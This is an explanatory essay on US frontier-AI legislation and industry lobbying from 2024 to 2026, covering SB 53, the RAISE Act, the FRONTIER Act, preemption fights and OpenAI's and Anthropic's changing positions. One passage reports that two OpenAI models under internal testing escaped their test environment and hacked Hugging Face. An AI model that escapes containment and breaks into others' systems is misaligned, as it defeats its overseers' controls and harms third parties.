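A few members had already proposed binding rules. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill that would have barred developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program, but it did not advance. Blackburn followed with the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, the bill would have required developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users and would have overridden certain state laws. This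 fits her objection to the moratorium, which would have preempted state laws without adding federal rules.

The first detailed bipartisan plan for frontier models came on 4 June 2026. Obernolte, the former chair of the House AI task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and explain how they assessed catastrophic risks. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office, the largest developers would also have to hire private verifiers, licensed by CAISI, to check their precautions continuously.

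In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The override would have lasted three years, and states could still have regulated how people used AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. Roll Call noted that nothing in the text distinguished this from ordinary preemption. The override also extended beyond laws on catastrophic risk to a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

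Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had signed the August 2024 letter urging Newsom to veto SB 1047, backed it.

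Obernolte, Trahan, Peters and three other members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the bill closely followed SB 1047 in places, including its threshold of 10^26 operations for defining a frontier model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly outside audit and report serious incidents. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records.

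The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. SB 1047 gave no California official comparable power to halt a model by administrative order.

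The sponsors had narrowed the preemption. States could not impose new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, but they kept their general laws, their child protection laws and their power to regulate companies that use AI. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. It does not mention the three-year limit in the June draft, so the preemption might be permanent.

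Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but supported the new bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also saw an improvement but still objected to the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

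LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees and no further action as of September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would have let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, took these terms from a Reuters report and noted that the negotiators had published no text. Because Thune controls the Senate's schedule, this draft was the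 best placed to reach a vote. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected a bipartisan bill as early as mid-September.

By early December attention had moved to three other proposals. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the text to follow. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December. The same week Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

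*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's bill would set no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. Most of the act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

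All three bills would set a federal floor and leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift may make Republican support harder to win. Obernolte had not joined Trahan's revised bill, though she was still talking to him, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for such bills, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by then, and Trump can veto those that Congress passes.

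| Measure | Binding safety duties on frontier developers? | Overrides state law? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bills OpenAI endorsed, 2024 | No | No | Expired in January 2025 |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Yes, reporting | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Moratorium, 2025 | No | Yes, for ten years, later five | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Preemption in the defense bill, 2025 | No agreed text | Yes | Left out of the bill |
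| Trump's order on state laws, December 2025 | No | Not by itself | In force |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, for three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, on catastrophic risk rules | Not passed; sponsor revised it |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not passed |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Yes, but no federal safety standards | Not stronger laws | Summary published |
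| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Yes, approval before release | Not stronger laws | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Yes | Not stronger laws | Discussion draft |

Members also proposed narrower measures in 2026. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, publicized a bipartisan House bill to require a kill switch for AI systems. The office of Rep. George Whitesides, another California Democrat, announced a bill directing CAISI to monitor AI systems that help build their successors. A separate Senate proposal would have had the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

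### What did become law or policy

Congress did pass a narrower AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated deepfakes, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2. On 13 January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Congress could therefore act quickly on AI when the harm was visible and few companies objected, but neither condition held for frontier safety for most of this period.

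Most new federal oversight of frontier models came from the White House. At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. By December the reviews had become much less voluntary in practice, judging by Hashim and colleagues' statement that Schiff's requirement for approval before release would "in effect" formalize the administration's approach. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

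This partly supports Kwon's prediction that federal bodies would take on the national security risks. But a president can drop such a policy as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. In September 2026, after three months of federal reviews, Schiff still said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that it was "fair to ask whether Congress is asleep at the wheel".

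### What the public wanted

Poll results on SB 1047 depended heavily on how the pollster described the bill. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, polled Californians three times in July and August 2024 and found support of 59, 65 and 70 percent. In the last poll, it told people the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Its question described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups that did not follow orders from "state bureaucrats", and companies leaving California. The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because few small startups could have reached the bill's spending thresholds.

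Neither question was about whether California should wait for Congress. The Pew Research Center, which had no stake in the bill, did not ask about that either when it surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024. It asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About 58 percent chose not far enough, and 21 percent chose too far.

Preemption polled badly when described as a limit on the states. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed Americans about the plan to block state AI laws through the defense bill. The survey was for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the plan. Respondents opposed it by 57 to 19 percent, and the rest were unsure. The plan offered no federal protections in exchange, so the result is weak evidence of how people would view a bill like the July FRONTIER Act, which paired preemption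 with binding duties.

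## What did the opponents of SB 1047 do when states legislated again?

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. With each bill, opponents of SB 1047 had another chance to argue that the state should wait for Congress. OpenAI kept asking for relief from state rules through most of 2025, then began to support state rules. Meanwhile, its president and Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign to override them.

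### OpenAI's offer to the White House

In March 2025, OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. The first section of its proposals was on preemption (Lehane, 2025). Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, who signed the submission, suggested a partnership between the federal government and AI companies that would give the companies "relief" from the 781 AI bills already introduced in the states that year.

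The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. Companies would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models on secure federal premises. In return they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

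OpenAI proposed no binding federal duties in exchange. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Federal agencies would coordinate technical standards for safeguarding models, but the proposal did not require anyone to meet them. Companies had some incentive to join, since only those that did would get the preemption, but Lehane set no minimum for what joining involved. In a footnote, he acknowledged that only Congress could override state law.

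In 2024 Kwon had argued that federal bodies had the expertise to regulate frontier models. Now OpenAI wanted those bodies to test and advise, and wanted states to lose the power to regulate. The change of president may explain part of this. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) noted that the Trump administration had signaled a hands-off approach, so a request for strict federal rules was unlikely to succeed. But Altman also changed his public position. He had recommended licensing to the Senate in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

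### The August letter to Newsom

OpenAI made a narrower request in California. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat some developers as already compliant with its rules. A developer could qualify either by signing a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or by making a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

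OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code and had already committed to testing with CAISI, so it would have met California's requirements almost as soon as they took effect. The letter did not name SB 53, but that was the frontier safety bill then before the legislature.

Lehane presented the request as a way to avoid duplication. He wrote that the European code already imposed requirements similar to those California was considering, and that national bodies could run tests that a state "simply cannot do", including some that require sensitive information and national security expertise. He also asked California to exempt small developers.

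One critic's essay, *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called this substitution rather than harmonization. Harmonizing rules means aligning definitions and paperwork while each government keeps its power to enforce. Under Lehane's proposal, California would have accepted other governments' arrangements in place of its own law. The essay added that CAISI's tests need not be public and that the European code makes public disclosure optional, whereas SB 53 requires it.

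The criticism is stronger for the federal route than for the European one. Signing the European code is voluntary, but the code is backed by a binding law, and the European Commission can fine companies that break that law. No such law backed CAISI's agreements. California would have waived its requirements in return for an agreement that it had not written and could not enforce.

### SB 53

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. He added its main safety provisions in July 2025, after a group of experts Newsom convened had recommended more transparency from developers (Zeff, 2025, *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*).

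The law kept several parts of SB 1047: a published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections, enforcement by the attorney general and the CalCompute research cluster. It also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but applied most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

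In SB 53, Wiener dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An earlier version of SB 53 kept outside audits, starting in 2030, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed them in late August. Penalties fell from a share of the cost of training to at most $1 million per violation. Developers must follow the safety plans they publish, but the law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

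These cuts removed much of what developers had objected to in 2024, but opposition continued. A California State Assembly analysis listed two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that the bill had some thoughtful provisions for startups but objected to states, rather than the federal government, taking the lead in governing a national market.

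Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, repeating Amodei's position from the year before that federal rules would be better but AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It then welcomed the law as a path toward harmonization with the federal government. SB 53 contains a small version of what Lehane had requested. California's emergency services office can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict.

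During the fight, OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had co-sponsored both California bills. Calvin complained that the subpoena demanded his private communications about SB 53. Kwon replied that it concerned OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk and that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. He said the law protected communities while letting the AI industry grow, and his office described it as filling a gap left by Congress. If Congress adopted national standards, he wanted California to align with them without weakening its own.

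Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that a law limited to the largest models could create a false sense of security. SB 53 is also limited to the largest models, and its revenue test narrows it further. SB 53's lighter duties and the experts' report therefore explain his change of mind better than the reasoning in his veto message does.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill, written by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

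Opponents again warned of a patchwork of state laws. The leaders of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), called the bill a clear example of state laws that would slow American progress and help China. Even Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the bill was too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the RAISE Act in December on the condition that legislators would rewrite it. New York governors often do this, and the legislature then makes the agreed changes in a separate bill called a chapter amendment. The rewrite, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. It removed the ban on risky releases, adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter deadline of 72 hours for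 incident reports and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Hochul said the two states had set a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final deal and called for a federal law. Bordelon (2026) reported in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that OpenAI's lobbyists had contributed substantially to the rules in both states, which largely matched what the company wanted. The two laws also weakened the patchwork argument, at least for frontier safety, because a developer that complied with one had done most of the work of complying with the other.

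### The investors and Leading the Future

In its long letter against SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz did not ask Congress to act, but by 2025 it was asking for federal preemption. It supported the moratorium, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and in December it published a plan for federal legislation. Under the plan, Congress would take charge of how companies develop models, while states would police harmful uses within their borders.

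The plan did include a federal requirement that developers disclose basic facts about a model, such as who built it, when they released it and what they intended it for. This is far less than SB 53 requires, since a developer could comply without describing how it would prevent a catastrophe. The firm has been fairly consistent about substance. In 2024 it objected to regulating model development, and its federal plan would regulate development very lightly.

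The firm also helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC, in August 2025 with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and other investors. The super PAC started with more than $100 million in commitments, and its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

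Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, compared the super PAC's spending in favor of a national framework that would override state rules with OpenAI's requests for stronger ones, and concluded that the constant was "who holds the pen". But the donations came from the Brockmans, not from OpenAI, and an executive's personal spending does not establish company policy. It can still affect how legislators respond to the company, because a state senator considering a bill that OpenAI says it supports may remember what happened to Bores.

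### OpenAI turns to the states

Lehane called OpenAI's new approach "reverse federalism". Large states would pass similar laws, which together would work as a national standard until Congress wrote them into federal law. Calvin said this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which added mandatory outside audits to the requirements that California and New York had adopted. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that even Calvin was pleasantly surprised. On 2 June the company proposed a federal framework that would codify the three states' laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

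OpenAI's support had limits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" beyond safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. He also said that states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. Kwon had made almost the same argument in 2024, but OpenAI now concluded that states could require disclosure and audits while federal experts did the testing.

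Later that month, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but it did so anyway. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organization's systems, and to strengthen security throughout development. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law.

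Lehane's position on 9 September was broader still. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, to set standards for AI auditors;
- SB 1119, to protect children who use companion chatbots;
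- AB 1864, to make companies that synthesize genes screen orders for dangerous ones.

He conceded that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills before. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that Newsom had signed two of the four bills the day before, although Lehane wrote that all four were on their way to him. If Stanciuc is right, two of the endorsements came too late to help.

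Lehane wrote, "Until Congress acts, states should continue to move to fill the vacuum." Kwon had not said in his letter what California should do if Congress failed to act, and Lehane's answer was very close to the one SB 1047's supporters gave in 2024. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that OpenAI's support came after the bill was signed.

OpenAI also emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass safety legislation, according to a Punchbowl News report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Six days later, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company supported "parts of" the FRONTIER Act. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments.

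OpenAI endorsed the July version of the bill, H.R. 9925, which included preemption and which Jay Obernolte's office had promoted as a "uniform national standard". Trahan published her revised plan, which would leave stronger state laws in place, only in November, so OpenAI's endorsement does not extend to it. Lehane had written in July that he wanted "a single national frontier safety regime", which a federal floor would not guarantee. In his September post, he neither asked Congress to override state laws nor promised to support a bill that left them in place.

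### Why did OpenAI change its position?

Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The August request fits this explanation well, because it addressed the gap the Hugging Face attack had exposed. OpenAI had also found that a new model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on the model until it had better security.

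However, OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits and published its federal framework before the attack. Lehane gave Bordelon a more political reason in May. He said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate whatever Washington did, so the remaining question was "what kind" of rules they would pass. Preemption had also failed twice in Congress by then. Lehane compared the plan to the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws. Privacy advocates mostly regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, but Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules.

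A wish to shape the rules would also explain OpenAI's support for SB 3444, another Illinois bill. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported that the bill would protect developers from liability for disasters that cause, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let the attorney general seek large penalties after a disaster.

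Some critics saw a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said stricter rules could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might also be needed. The moat argument is weak for SB 53 because the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Lehane wanted to keep startups exempt. The argument would be stronger if legislators later lowered the threshold.

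The order of events suggests more than one explanation is right. The prospect of state laws, and the failure of preemption, probably led OpenAI to work with the states. The summer's incidents better explain why it then asked for stricter rules than those already in force. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was unimpressed by the industry's change of position. He pointed out in the Guardian that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

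### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic moved partly in the opposite direction. In June 2025 Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times and called for a federal transparency standard, which he said could eventually supersede state laws. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, along with the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

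In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's bill much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Both bills required outside evaluations, but Anthropic's set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

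The draft also made it hard to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend one by order, but Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might leave the public with less protection than existing law.

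Hashim did find improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security, models escaping containment and AI systems that automate AI research. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared federal enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other problems.

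### The House Democrats

Eshoo and Cárdenas left Congress in January 2025. The other signers of the August 2024 letter, and Pelosi, soon voted on the budget package that contained the moratorium. Every House Democrat voted against the package, including Pelosi, Lofgren and Khanna. The vote is weak evidence of their views on AI, since Democrats opposed the package's tax and spending measures anyway.

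Khanna criticized the moratorium itself, saying it would stop states from passing basic protections for workers and consumers. This is compatible with his opposition to SB 1047, because in the 2024 letter he objected to one bill aimed at developers, while the moratorium would have suspended state laws on many other uses of AI.

Peters is the clearest case of an opponent who followed the appeal to Congress with federal legislation. The letter he signed in 2024 described methods for understanding AI risk as still in their infancy, and in 2026 he helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. His support for the bill suggests he came to think the science, or the danger, had advanced far enough to justify binding rules.
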